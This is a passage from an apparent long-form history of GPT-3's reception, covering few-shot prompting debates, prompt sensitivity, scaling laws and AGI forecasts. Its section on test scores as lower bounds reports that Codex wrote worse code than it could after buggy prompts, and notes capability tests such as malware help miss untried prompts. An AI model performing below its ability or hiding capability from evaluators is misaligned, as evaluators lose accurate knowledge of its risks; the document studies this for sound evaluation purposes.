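Locating a task changes only the first factor. Suppose, for illustration, that given a sum with no examples, the model assigns odds of 3 to 1 to ordinary addition, and that each correct example is 30 times as probable under addition as under the alternatives. After one example the odds are 90 to 1, and after two they are 2,700 to 1. The score should therefore jump with the first example and then stop rising, as it did for two-digit addition.

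Locating explains the symbol-removal task less well. GPT-3's score rose from 45.4% with one example to 67.2% with a hundred. An unusual task starts with lower odds and so takes more examples to locate, but not many more. Even a task that started at a million to one against would become the most likely after five such examples. Locating might still explain the rise if each example carried less information than that, but the table's scores for one and a hundred examples aren't enough to tell. The smaller 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 73.0% with one example to 55.5% with fifty, which neither learning nor locating would predict.

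### Whether the scores were flattening or jumping

nostalgebraist's other complaint was about the future of the method. He went through the paper's graphs of score against model size and found many that were mostly flat by 175 billion parameters, with a gap to fine-tuned models that looked unlikely to close. Others were too noisy to read. He expected people with a real task to go on collecting a few days' worth of examples and fine-tuning a model on them.

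A commenter called dxu objected that a score might stay at chance through several sizes of model and then rise quickly once a model is large enough. dxu listed eight tasks where this seemed to have happened by 175 billion parameters, including arithmetic, the removal of symbols, and several of the SuperGLUE tests. If skills could appear this suddenly, a larger model might succeed at the tasks that GPT-3 failed. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and decided that the jumps were random noise from too little data. He saw no use in arguing further about how to read the graphs.

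The numbers in the paper's appendix allow a better answer than either gave, and it differs from task to task. Each arithmetic score comes from 2,000 problems, so chance moves it by only about one point. Accuracy on two-digit addition with fifty examples rose from 55.5% at 13 billion parameters to 100% at 175 billion, and accuracy at removing symbols from words rose from 27.3% to 67.2% on a test of 10,000 words, both too much to be noise. On the last round of the test of whether one sentence follows from another, the score rose by less than six points, but Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation at 1.2, so that rise was probably real too.

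nostalgebraist was on firmer ground with the SuperGLUE tests. One that dxu listed, called CB, went from 66.1% to 82.1% at the last step, having fallen from 69.6% to 60.7% between two smaller sizes. Those percentages fit a set of just 56 questions, where a single answer is worth 1.8 points. When OpenAI submitted GPT-3 to the official test, with different questions, it scored 75.6%. On another, about what pronouns refer to, the two largest models had exactly the same score.

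Even where the jump is real, it may not have been sudden. OpenAI trained no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a more than thirteenfold gap. A skill that improved steadily across that gap would look the same on the graph as one that appeared all at once.

Some of the curves that nostalgebraist called flat were still rising. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, accuracy with examples rose from 60.8% to 65.4% over the same thirteenfold increase in size. The best fine-tuned system scored 87.2%. If every further thirteenfold increase had added the same 4.6 points, GPT-3 would have needed to be some 200,000 times larger to match it. That arithmetic supports his practical conclusion, but only if nothing except size changed.

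dxu also accused him of judging with hindsight, since he had made no prediction about GPT-3 before he saw it. He answered that he would have predicted better text prediction, better scores on the benchmarks, and a continuing lead for fine-tuning, all of which had happened. He was not sceptical about language models, he said. He had fine-tuned GPT-2 on at least eleven collections of text, and ran a blog-posting program built on it. He thought that GPT-2 already had a noisy understanding of most things the benchmarks measured, so a larger model's good marks didn't surprise him. Other commenters did raise their odds that scaling would lead to general AI.

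### The case that GPT-3 had learned to learn

The writer Gwern read the same results in the opposite way. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his long essay on GPT-3, he argues that the model had "learned to learn". In his account, a network memorises at first, because it can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of adding. But the training text contains far more sums than that, and a table of them all would be enormous. At some point the general method can predict the text using less space than memorisation, so training favours it.

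He then applied the same reasoning one level up. Web text contains a vast number of small, slightly different tasks. Learning each one separately is inefficient, and a general procedure for working out the current task from the text so far would be more efficient. GPT-2 was perhaps too small, or trained too briefly, to learn such a procedure, while GPT-3 was large enough. This also mattered to safety researchers because a procedure learned in training might pursue its own goals.

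Gwern also thought that the benchmarks understated GPT-3's abilities, because OpenAI had used poor prompts and tokens are badly suited to arithmetic. The scores would not have led him to expect the jokes and poems he got from the model. He wanted tests of flexible ability, perhaps like the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet.

His account explains why a general learning procedure would help a predictor, but it doesn't show that training produced one. GPT-3's arithmetic casts some doubt on whether it did. If the pressure to stop memorising and start calculating had been effective, accuracy should not have collapsed between three digits and four. The way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens may explain part of the drop, but then it is hard to tell from arithmetic whether the model had learned a general method.

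### The test with fake arithmetic

In the comments, a reader asked whether any of GPT-3's answers counted against its having a general reasoning ability. nostalgebraist replied that he would first want to test it on fake arithmetics, systems in which the symbols have made-up meanings. If GPT-3 reasoned generally, he expected three results:

- Its scores on fake arithmetic would be roughly as good as on real arithmetic, or a little worse.
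- They would be far above random guessing.
- They would depend on how simple the made-up rules were, and much less on how closely the rules resembled real arithmetic.

One test could use the symbol @ to mean "double the first number and add the second" without stating that rule in the prompt. The prompt would give only 3 @ 7 = 13, 4 @ 4 = 12 and 1 @ 5 = 7, then ask for 2 @ 7. A model that can only locate operations it knows will try addition and multiplication, neither of which fits the examples, and may well answer 9 or 14. A model that works out the rule will answer 11. With single digits from 1 to 9 there are 25 possible answers, so a random guess among them would be right about 4% of the time.

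The third expected result needs a second system for comparison. In this system, + has its normal meaning, except that ten of the hundred pairs of digits have arbitrary answers. It is close to real arithmetic but takes longer to describe than the @ rule, because the description has to list the exceptions. A model that can only add would score 90% on this system and close to zero on @, while a model that learns rules would master @ more easily. Comparing the two systems therefore separates a model that recognises arithmetic from one that reasons about rules, which a test on real sums cannot do.

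The reader who had asked the question suggested a similar prompt with an invented operator, and thought it fair to expect no more of GPT-3 than of a ten-year-old. dxu pointed out that many adults would fail, and that intelligence tests use such items for that reason. A low score would therefore not prove that GPT-3 lacked general reasoning, though nostalgebraist would have had trouble explaining away a high one. Nobody in the discussion reported running the test.

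Another reader argued that GPT-3's arithmetic showed it was learning, since its scores rose when the prompt had examples and its weights had not changed. But the scores would also rise if the examples only helped the model locate a skill it already had. The word-unscrambling tasks were better evidence of learning, and nostalgebraist conceded that they might be relevant. He set aside the tasks with invented words and analogies because he was asking about reasoning that has nothing to do with English.

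### What nostalgebraist took back

In a later review of *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, its author stood by most of it. He thought that OpenAI had caused a lot of confusion by describing few-shot prompting as "meta-learning", or learning how to learn, and that later evidence supported his view. He also still thought that the GPT-3 paper had focused too much on matching the scores of older, smaller, fine-tuned models, when GPT-3 could probably do things that no earlier model could.

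He withdrew his complaint about the name GPT-3 and his claim that the paper was just about the least interesting one on transformers imaginable in 2020. He now wrote that it was worth knowing what happens over such a large increase in scale, even if the answer was nothing especially new. He still believed that scaled-up transformers are fundamentally like smaller ones, but he had treated this as settled when it wasn't.

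His largest mistake was about OpenAI's intentions. He had taken few-shot prompting as a demonstration, because he thought it obvious that nobody would use it for real work. He was surprised when OpenAI began offering outside programmers access to GPT-3 through prompts. OpenAI was right that people would use language models this way. Most people now type to them in ordinary language, although developers first fine-tune the models to follow instructions, which OpenAI had deliberately not done for the GPT-3 paper.

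### Later experiments on what the examples do

Min and colleagues tested the idea of task location directly in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). They replaced the correct answers in prompts' worked examples with random ones, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative". A model that learned the task from the examples should have done much worse, but accuracy on multiple-choice and classification tests barely fell across twelve models, including GPT-3. The models seem to have used the examples mainly to find out what sort of text to expect, what the possible answers were, and how to format them.

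This is good evidence for nostalgebraist's reading of the ordinary benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence about tasks like unscrambling or the @ rule, because Min and colleagues tested models on language tasks that their training text had probably prepared them for. A model can't have learned a rule in training if the rule exists only in the prompt, so the answers in the examples have to matter for those tasks.

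In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind in-context learning in attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Some heads, which they called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more probable. If "farduddle" followed "crazy" earlier in the text, an induction head raises the chance that it will follow "crazy" again. These heads appeared early in training, during the same short period in which the models suddenly became much better at using earlier text.

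An induction head works on any tokens, even in combinations the model has never seen, so it is a very simple example of the kind of general procedure Gwern had in mind. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence that these heads were responsible for in-context learning in small models with only attention layers, but only correlational evidence for larger models. They also defined in-context learning differently from Brown and colleagues, as how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than early in it. A model could improve on that measure by copying patterns from earlier in the text, without learning any new task.

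In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, which produce an internal code for the task that the examples demonstrate. They disabled each kind in turn in twelve language models. Few-shot accuracy depended mostly on the function vector heads, especially in the larger models, and many of these heads had been induction heads earlier in training. Locating a task would require roughly this kind of internal code. The fake arithmetic was meant to test whether a model can also build such a code for a rule it has never encountered.

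## Prompt sensitivity and the difficulty of measuring what a model can do

If the examples in a prompt mainly help a model locate a task, a prompt that points to the wrong task can make a model look less capable than it is. Users ran into this problem as soon as OpenAI let them try GPT-3 in the summer of 2020.

### Giraffes, horses and the sun

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Kevin Lacker (2020), a software engineer with early access, tested how close GPT-3 was to passing for a person. Lacker began every session with the question-and-answer prompt that OpenAI suggested, which contained five sensible questions, such as who won the World Series in 1995, each with its correct answer. GPT-3 then answered correctly that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight, but it also answered that a foot has two eyes and that the sun and a blade of grass have one each. When Lacker asked how many rainbows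 it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, it answered two.

Lacker concluded that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to say that a question was nonsense. But OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue text, and every question in the prompt had a confident answer. A text like that probably continues the same way, so "The sun has one eye" may be a good prediction even for a model that can tell the question is absurd. A bad answer from a text predictor may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, or that it is continuing a text in which a bad answer is likely.

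AI Weirdness' *All your questions answered* describes a similar test with no worked examples in the prompt. Given only the question of how many eyes a horse has, GPT-3 was right once in ten tries, and one of its answers was nine. The blogger then turned down the creativity setting, which controls how often the program picks a less likely token, and GPT-3 answered every time that a horse has four eyes, two in front and two in back. Unlucky random draws therefore can't be the whole explanation. GPT-3 may still have misread the prompt, as the blogger noticed that it treated some questions as the start of a joke.

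Suppose a model is asked a question about horses whose correct answer is "two". It gives a 60% chance that the question opens a joke and a 40% chance that it opens a quiz. In a joke it would answer "two" 5% of the time, and in a quiz 95% of the time. Its overall score is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 41%. A second model that treats every question as a quiz but is worse at answering questions about animals could also score 41%. A tester has to change the prompt to tell them apart. If the new prompt makes it obvious that the question is from a quiz, the first model's score rises to 95% and the second's stays at 41%.

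### Prompts that let GPT-3 reject nonsense

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI responded to Lacker by rewriting the prompt. His version opened by describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and it added two nonsense questions as examples. With this prompt, GPT-3 began to reject Lacker's absurd questions.

Arram Sabeti, who also had early access, extended the prompt and tried it on more questions in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020). GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions. It missed one about the volume of a square, a mistake people make too. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions. Five of the seven it wrongly rejected were about information it could not have had, such as the password to a particular person's email account.

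Some of Sabeti's other results suggest that GPT-3 was partly matching words. It rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" when the only examples in the prompt that began with "How" were nonsense. After he added two sensible "How" questions, it answered correctly. It also rejected a question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows, presumably because a nonsense example mentioned both Hawaii and rainbows.

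The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was distinguishing ordinary questions from unusual ones, and that it separated sense from nonsense only by accident. Davis (2022) allowed it a third reply, "I don't know", for sensible questions it couldn't answer. GPT-3 rejected as nonsense a question about whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand, but replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. From a very small sample, Davis judged that it did better than chance but was not reliable.

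Lacker's prompt had therefore hidden an ability, though a rough one. The prompt also doesn't fully explain why GPT-3 tended not to admit ignorance. In the comments on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a LessWrong post defending the "yo be real" prompt, one reader argued that GPT-3 didn't say "I don't know" unprompted because of its training text. Another replied that people write those words online all the time, and that ChatGPT still often made things up even after further training on human feedback.

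### Gwern's asymmetry

Gwern concluded from his own experiments that summer that sampling from a model can prove it has some knowledge, if its answer is too good to be luck. Sampling can't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, because a wrong answer shows only that one prompt failed. He compared this to IQ tests, which people can easily fail on purpose but are unlikely to ace by accident.

Gwern wanted critics to rule out four causes of failure before claiming a limit: too little text in the input, a poor prompt, tokens that hide individual letters and digits, and noisy random sampling. Marcus and Davis, for example, had looked for GPT-3's failures through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version fine-tuned on adventure stories. According to Gwern, when Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them. Like Alexander's rerun of Marcus's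 prompts, this retest used only prompts that had already produced failures.

Matt Brockman's work is better evidence. It concerns word-in-context, the SuperGLUE test of whether a word means the same in two sentences, on which GPT-3 had scored at chance. In the summer of 2020 Brockman split the task into steps:

1. GPT-3 reads the first sentence, in which a character named Tom uses the word, and continues a line in which Tom explains what he meant by it.
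2. It does the same for the second sentence, with its first explanation still in the prompt, so that it can repeat the explanation if the meaning is the same.
3. It reads both explanations, one now credited to Tom and the other to Jerry, and answers whether the two are basically saying the same thing.

GPT-3 got 442 of 638 questions right, or 69%. Guessing would score 50%, give or take two points. In 2023 Brockman ran the original GPT-3 again with simpler prompts that still asked for the meanings first (*So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do Word in Context*).

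| Prompt given to the original GPT-3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's, with 32 examples | 49.4% |
| Tom and Jerry, with explanations (2020) | 69% |
| Plain text, with 10 examples | 60% |
| The same in a data format called JSON | 57% |
| The same as computer code | 55% |
| Computer code, no examples | 47% |

OpenAI's figure comes from the official test and Brockman's from the practice questions, but the spread is too wide for that difference to matter much. Brockman also ran later versions, warning that OpenAI might have trained them on the practice questions. One scored 39% with plain text and 65% with code, so further training had not removed the sensitivity to the prompt.

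Repeated failures can be evidence that a model lacks an ability, although Gwern's rule, taken to its limit, would let a defender dismiss any failure by saying that a better prompt exists. Gwern himself tried to teach GPT-3 parity, the task of deciding whether a string of digits contains an even or odd number of ones. The probabilities it gave the two answers stayed almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added. A model with a partial grasp of the rule would probably have leaned slightly towards the right answer.

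### How much the order of the examples matters

In early 2021 several groups measured the effect of prompts under controlled conditions. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 models label film reviews as positive or negative after four labelled examples. They tested ten sets of four examples, each in all 24 possible orders. With the 2.7-billion-parameter model, reordering the same examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%, near the best systems of the time. Scores still varied widely with 16 examples, and larger models did not always reduce the variation.

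They traced the variation to three biases:

- *Frequent answers.* The model favoured answers that appeared often in the prompt. On a test of facts, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have.
- *Recent answers.* It favoured answers near the end. When three positive reviews came before one negative review, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
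- *Common words.* It favoured words that are common in its training text. On a test with equal numbers of items in 14 categories, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

To correct for these biases, the researchers replaced the review with "N/A", which has no content to judge. An unbiased model would give each label 50%. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%. They then divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A":

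q(label) ∝ p(label | review) / p(label | "N/A")

Suppose a model gives 60% to "Positive" and 40% to "Negative" for a review, but 61.8% and 38.2% when there is no review. Dividing the first pair by the second gives 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative". The answer changes to "Negative" because the model leaned less towards "Positive" with the review than without one. This correction, called contextual calibration, needs no labelled data beyond the prompt, and it raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

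The researchers found that one prompt made the model call too many film reviews positive. When they counted a review as positive only if the model gave that label a probability of at least 68%, instead of the usual 50%, the labels were right 94% of the time. The model's probabilities already separated good reviews from bad ones, and the usual cut-off was in the wrong place. The researchers needed labelled reviews to find the better cut-off, but moving it could not have taught the model anything about films.

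*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that changing the order of the examples in a prompt could make the difference between near-record scores and random guessing at every model size tested. A good order for one model was not reliably good for another. To choose an order, the researchers had the model write its own practice questions, then compared orders by entropy, a measure of how evenly the model's answers are spread. An order that makes the model give the same label to everything has low entropy and is probably bad. Choosing orders this way improved accuracy by an average of 13% in relative terms across eleven tasks. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that order still has a significant effect and that universally good orders are difficult to identify.

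Brown and colleagues drew their examples at random, so the scores in the GPT-3 paper are closer to what an average prompt would get than to the best the model could do.

### Prompts with no examples

Worked examples can also mislead a model. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, found that prompts without examples could significantly outperform few-shot prompts on GPT-3. In translation from French, labelling the two sentences "French:" and "English:" beat OpenAI's ten-example prompt. With a single example, GPT-3 sometimes continued as though the example's content were relevant to the next sentence. They concluded that in such cases the examples help to locate a task the model has already learned, as nostalgebraist had guessed in 2020. If so, a clear description of the task can do the same.

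In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues put the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then prompted it for a final answer. They used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had later trained to follow instructions. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems. Putting irrelevant remarks in the same position did not help.

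Here the extra sentence probably helped by getting the model to write out intermediate results, rather than by clarifying the question. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that must answer immediately has to solve the whole problem in one step. If it writes out intermediate results, it can use them in later computation. Gwern had noticed in 2020 that GPT-3 could solve some problems in a step-by-step dialogue that it failed when it had to answer at once.

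### When the person supplies part of the answer

These gains raise the question of how much of the result is due to the model. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that researchers often chose their prompts and settings using many labelled examples that never appeared in the prompt. Someone might try fifty prompts on a thousand labelled questions, keep the best one and report that the model had learned from ten examples, even though the method also used the other thousand.

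"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" (2021) tested two ways of choosing a prompt when a researcher has only a few labelled examples in total. Cross-validation hides some of the examples, checks how well the model predicts them from the rest, and repeats this with different ones hidden. Minimum description length picks the prompt that lets the model encode the examples' labels in the fewest bits. On average, both methods were only marginally better than picking a prompt at random and far worse than choosing with extra labelled data. They often favoured settings that did significantly worse than random picks.

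Perez and colleagues concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated few-shot ability. This is consistent with Gwern's rule, because a model that succeeds with a well-chosen prompt has the ability in some form. But a user without the labelled data may be unable to find that prompt.

nostalgebraist had a broader objection to tuning. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, argued that someone who keeps improving a prompt is adding human knowledge of language and of the task, so that the test measures a combination of person and machine. Brockman's prompt fits this description. GPT-3 wrote the definitions and compared them, but Brockman worked out that defining the word twice would make the comparison easier.

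A skilful questioner can supply the answer through the wording of the question. Lacker found that GPT-3 wrongly rated a pencil heavier than a toaster. A person who rewords that question until the reply is right will nearly always succeed, since there are only two possible replies. It is much harder to get right answers this way when one fixed prompt is used for hundreds of questions. If twenty prompts all produced guesses on Brockman's 638 questions, the best would score about 54%, well short of his 69%. "Let's think step by step" is an even cleaner case, since the same five words came after every problem and contained no hint about any of them.

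nostalgebraist thought prompting could mislead in the other direction too. Training rewards a model for predicting ignorant and careless writers as well as good ones, so it has to work out which abilities not to show. Prompting therefore tends to underestimate what a model knows. Larger models are also better at guessing what the prompt's author wants. If a larger model scores higher, part of the rise may come from better guessing and only part from greater skill at the task, so a graph of scores against size can exaggerate the growth in skill.

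He proposed instead training the model, or a small addition to it, on the task itself. He compared this to putting food at the end of a maze, since the training directly pushes the model to use whatever abilities it has. Without such training, GPT-3's published results were hard to interpret. On most tasks, few-shot GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a transformer some 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its few-shot scores indicated, or its extra size had helped very little, and he wrote that no amount of prompting could settle which was true.

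Fine-tuning has a weakness too, because it may add the ability it is meant to reveal. nostalgebraist doubted that this mattered much, since researchers could get most of the benefit by adjusting only a small set of weights that strengthen or weaken existing patterns. He later withdrew his claim that nobody knew how to test GPT models in this way. P-tuning, a method from March 2021 that trains the prompt instead of the model, had already made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE.

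### Test scores as lower bounds

For safety researchers, this matters most when a low score would be good news. A developer might test whether a model can help someone to write malware and find that it fails. The result covers only the prompts the developer tried. If s(m) is the model's score under a method m, T is the set of methods that testers tried, and M is the set of all methods that someone could use, then:

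max s(m) over T ≤ max s(m) over M

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do, and the bound can rise after release without any change to the weights. GPT-3 was two years old when Kojima and colleagues reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt improved its scores on reasoning problems. A score is not a lower bound if the model has memorised the test or the questioner has supplied the answers. But ordinary human help is no reason to discount a score when assessing the risk of misuse, because people who misuse a model will also bring skill and patience. Such help does matter when assessing how close the model is to working on its own.

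OpenAI's work on Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on public code, gave researchers a measured case of a model performing below its ability. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Mark Chen, Jerry Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave Codex programming tasks with other code before them in the prompt. When that code contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it did after correct code, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap.

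A program that starts with careless code probably continues with careless code, and a larger model is better at predicting this. So when prompted with careless code, Codex produced worse code than it could, even though the user would have wanted better. Chen and colleagues treated this as a failure of alignment. The Alignment Research Center later studied a related problem, how to get a model to report the information it has, under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". Lacker's results could be read as a weakness that a larger model would not have, but the Codex experiment suggests that scaling alone may widen the gap between a model's ability and its behaviour.

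Codex's score also depended heavily on the number of attempts. It solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems when it wrote one program for each. When it wrote 100 for each, at least one was correct for 70.2% of the problems. Someone who can run and check the programs can find the correct ones, and so benefits from the higher rate.

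## How GPT-3 moved forecasts of when general AI would arrive

Forecasters could compare successive language models by their loss on ordinary text, which involves no prompt, whereas a model's score on a task can change with the prompt's wording. By early 2020, OpenAI's researchers could predict this loss.

### The loss formula

Four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how the loss falls as models grow. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and fitted curves to the results. The shape of the network made little difference. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of the 48-layer GPT-2 design. Size, text and computing power mattered far more. For a model with N parameters, trained on plenty of text until it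 has almost stopped improving, they found:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N excludes the parameters that turn tokens into numbers, but these are a small share of a large model. For GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters, the fraction is about 58,700, and raising it to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.30. For GPT-3's 175 billion, the fraction is about 503 and the loss is 1.60. The formula predicts that loss falls by 30%, which lowers perplexity from about ten to about five.

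That improvement took 117 times as many parameters. Each doubling of parameters lowers the loss by only 5%, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many. For computing power, the exponent is 0.050, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The deep learning textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about small exponents and treats such laws as descriptions of the range that researchers measured.

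The curve held for GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger than any model Kaplan and colleagues had trained. Nobody had known in January 2020 whether it would hold at that size. Even nostalgebraist, who found the GPT-3 paper disappointing, agreed that the loss had kept falling smoothly up to 175 billion parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out where their own formulas had to fail. By their fit, the most efficient way to lower the loss was to use most of any extra computing power on a bigger model and very little on more text, so that ten times the computing power would mean less than twice the text. But by their formula for text, so little extra text can lower the loss by only about 7%, while by their formula for computing power the loss should fall by 11%. The two curves cross at around a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing power. (A petaflop/s-day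 is a day's work at a million billion operations per second.) The researchers warned that the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten either way. They conjectured that a model might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text.

GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, over a third of the way to the crossing point. One LessWrong reader took comfort in this, since GPT-4 might be no better than GPT-3. But the crossing point depended on the fitted numbers, and *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) recounts that Hoffmann and colleagues got different ones in 2022. They concluded that developers had been training models on too little text. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat a 280-billion-parameter model trained with about as much computing power.

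### Which abilities a lower loss brings

The formula has no term for arithmetic, translation or planning, so a forecaster who knows a future model's loss still doesn't know what the model will be able to do.

If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and learning to add lowers the loss on those tokens by 4, the average loss falls by 0.0004. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that training the same model from two different random starting points changes the loss by about 0.02, which is fifty times as much. A model could therefore learn to add without a visible change in its loss curve. The researchers compared this to an economy, whose steady growth doesn't show which inventions lie behind it, and listed how loss relates to performance on useful tasks as an open question.

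A 30% fall may also understate the improvement. People's writing is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach zero loss. If the lowest possible loss were, for illustration, 1.0, the avoidable loss would have fallen by more than half, from 1.30 to 0.60. Nobody knew the true minimum. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that their models were approaching it, and noted that close to the minimum even a small improvement in loss might mean a large gain in quality.

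### Gwern's scaling hypothesis

People who concluded from GPT-3 that general AI might be near were relying on roughly this chain of reasoning:

1. The loss kept falling as predicted, up to 175 billion parameters.
2. As it fell, the models gained abilities that nobody had trained them for.
3. A model 100 times larger would gain more of them.
4. A model of some affordable size would have enough of them to count as general AI.
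5. Somebody would soon pay for it.

OpenAI had measured the falling loss and many of the new abilities. Researchers who expected a larger model to gain more abilities were extrapolating, but a similar extrapolation from GPT-2 had just succeeded. Nobody had measured how much scale general AI would need.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argued that intelligence comes from simple neural units and simple learning algorithms, applied to varied experience at a scale that nobody had yet reached. On this view, complicated designs are unnecessary because problems that look like flaws in small networks disappear in large ones. For example, game-playing agents trained on hundreds of levels of a game learned those levels and did worse on others, but agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

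GPT-3 surprised him. Other laboratories' models, the largest of which had 17 billion parameters, had led him to think that making models larger was already bringing diminishing returns, and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 passed that size with no noticeable change in the trend. It also used a 2018 design with known flaws, so he expected improvements from fixing those as well as from increasing size. He did not see cost as an obstacle. GPT-3 used only about twice the computing power that OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program, and he thought companies could already afford models with trillions of parameters.

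Gwern asked how anyone could predict which abilities would emerge and when, and had no answer. This makes the scaling hypothesis hard to test, because if a model isn't generally intelligent, a supporter can always say that it is too small. He conceded that the hypothesis was difficult to prove in advance. For dates he fell back on older projections, such as those of the roboticist Hans Moravec, which predicted that the first systems somewhat short of human ability would arrive in the 2020s.

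### The overhang argument

The machine learning researcher Andy Jones argued in July 2020 that somebody would soon pay to build a far more powerful AI system. He worried that AI was in an overhang, a period in which people can already build such a system but have not realised it. Once they do, progress jumps.

Jones argued that the largest technology companies could afford much larger models. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in computing power and another $10 million in salaries. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and a similar sum on equipment. A project 100 times larger than GPT-3 might cost a billion dollars, which any of them could fund if its executives came to see language models as a source of profit. Jones expected GPT-3 to set off such projects at companies like Google and Facebook within months.

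Under the formula for computing power, a hundredfold increase would lower the loss by about another 20%. Jones's figures cover only what companies could afford, not whether the increase would bring general AI. His prediction of months also depended on executives agreeing with him quickly.

Also in July, the LessWrong writer orthonormal compared the GPT models to stages in a child's development. Orthonormal had been telling people for years that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, might be one or two breakthroughs away. The difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggested to orthonormal that no more breakthroughs might be needed, and that GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be enough. If each increase in scale brings a new stage, and only a moderate number of stages remain, then more computing power and refinement would lead to transformative AI. Orthonormal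 was very unsure how many stages remained, but now found it plausible that transformative AI was a few years away, which made work on aligning such models more urgent.

The single jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 can show that a new stage is possible, but not how many stages are left before general AI, and the forecast depends on that number.

### How far people moved

Several people put numbers on how their views had changed. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, the robotics researcher Alex Irpan (2020) compared the dates he gave in 2015 with new ones. He defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all (95% or more) economically valuable work. Other numbers come from comments on nostalgebraist's critique of the GPT-3 paper and in *gpt 3 fiction samples*, a LessWrong thread about stories GPT-3 had written.

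| Who | Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irpan | 10% chance of AGI by | 2045 | 2035 |
| Irpan | 50% chance of AGI by | 2050 | 2045 |
| Irpan | 90% chance of AGI by | 2070 | 2070 |
| A commenter on the critique | Language models can go on scaling up | 60% | 90% |
| The same commenter | Transformative AI is within 5 years | 20% | 30% |
| Another commenter on the critique | Scaling current methods leads to superintelligence | under 30% | over 60% |
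| A reader of the stories | 50% chance of human-level AGI within | 40 years | 10 years |

For the commenter on the critique, GPT-3 was strong evidence that scaling works but weak evidence that it would soon transform the world. The commenter's probability for the first claim rose from 60% to 90%, which multiplies the odds by six. The probability for the second rose from 20% to 30%, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.7.

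The second commenter multiplied the odds by at least 3.5. This commenter had tried many ways to make GPT-2 do basic arithmetic and failed, and took GPT-3's sums as a sign that language, mathematics and abstract reasoning differ only in complexity. Someone who thinks that examples in a prompt merely locate a skill from training would not make that inference. The reader of the stories made an even larger change, from even odds within 40 years to even odds within 10. If the yearly chance of success is constant, that raises it from about 1.7% to about 6.7%.

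Another reader in the thread changed their forecast because of GPT-3's parodies of Harry Potter in the styles of different writers. The reader had seen GPT-2 as a very advanced program for imitating word patterns, but thought the parodies seemed to require some kind of reasoning. If they did not, reasoning might matter less than the reader had assumed.

*gpt 3 etc* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a correspondent who had expected AGI in 20 to 50 years but could now imagine textbooks dating a preliminary form of it to 2020 or 2021. The correspondent noted that GPT-2 came only about 8 months after GPT-1, and GPT-3 only about 14 months after GPT-2, and that simple projections put a much more powerful model one or two years away. Those projections assume that parameter counts would keep rising at the same rate, but the jump to GPT-3 was possible partly because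 GPT-2 was so cheap.

### Irpan's reasons

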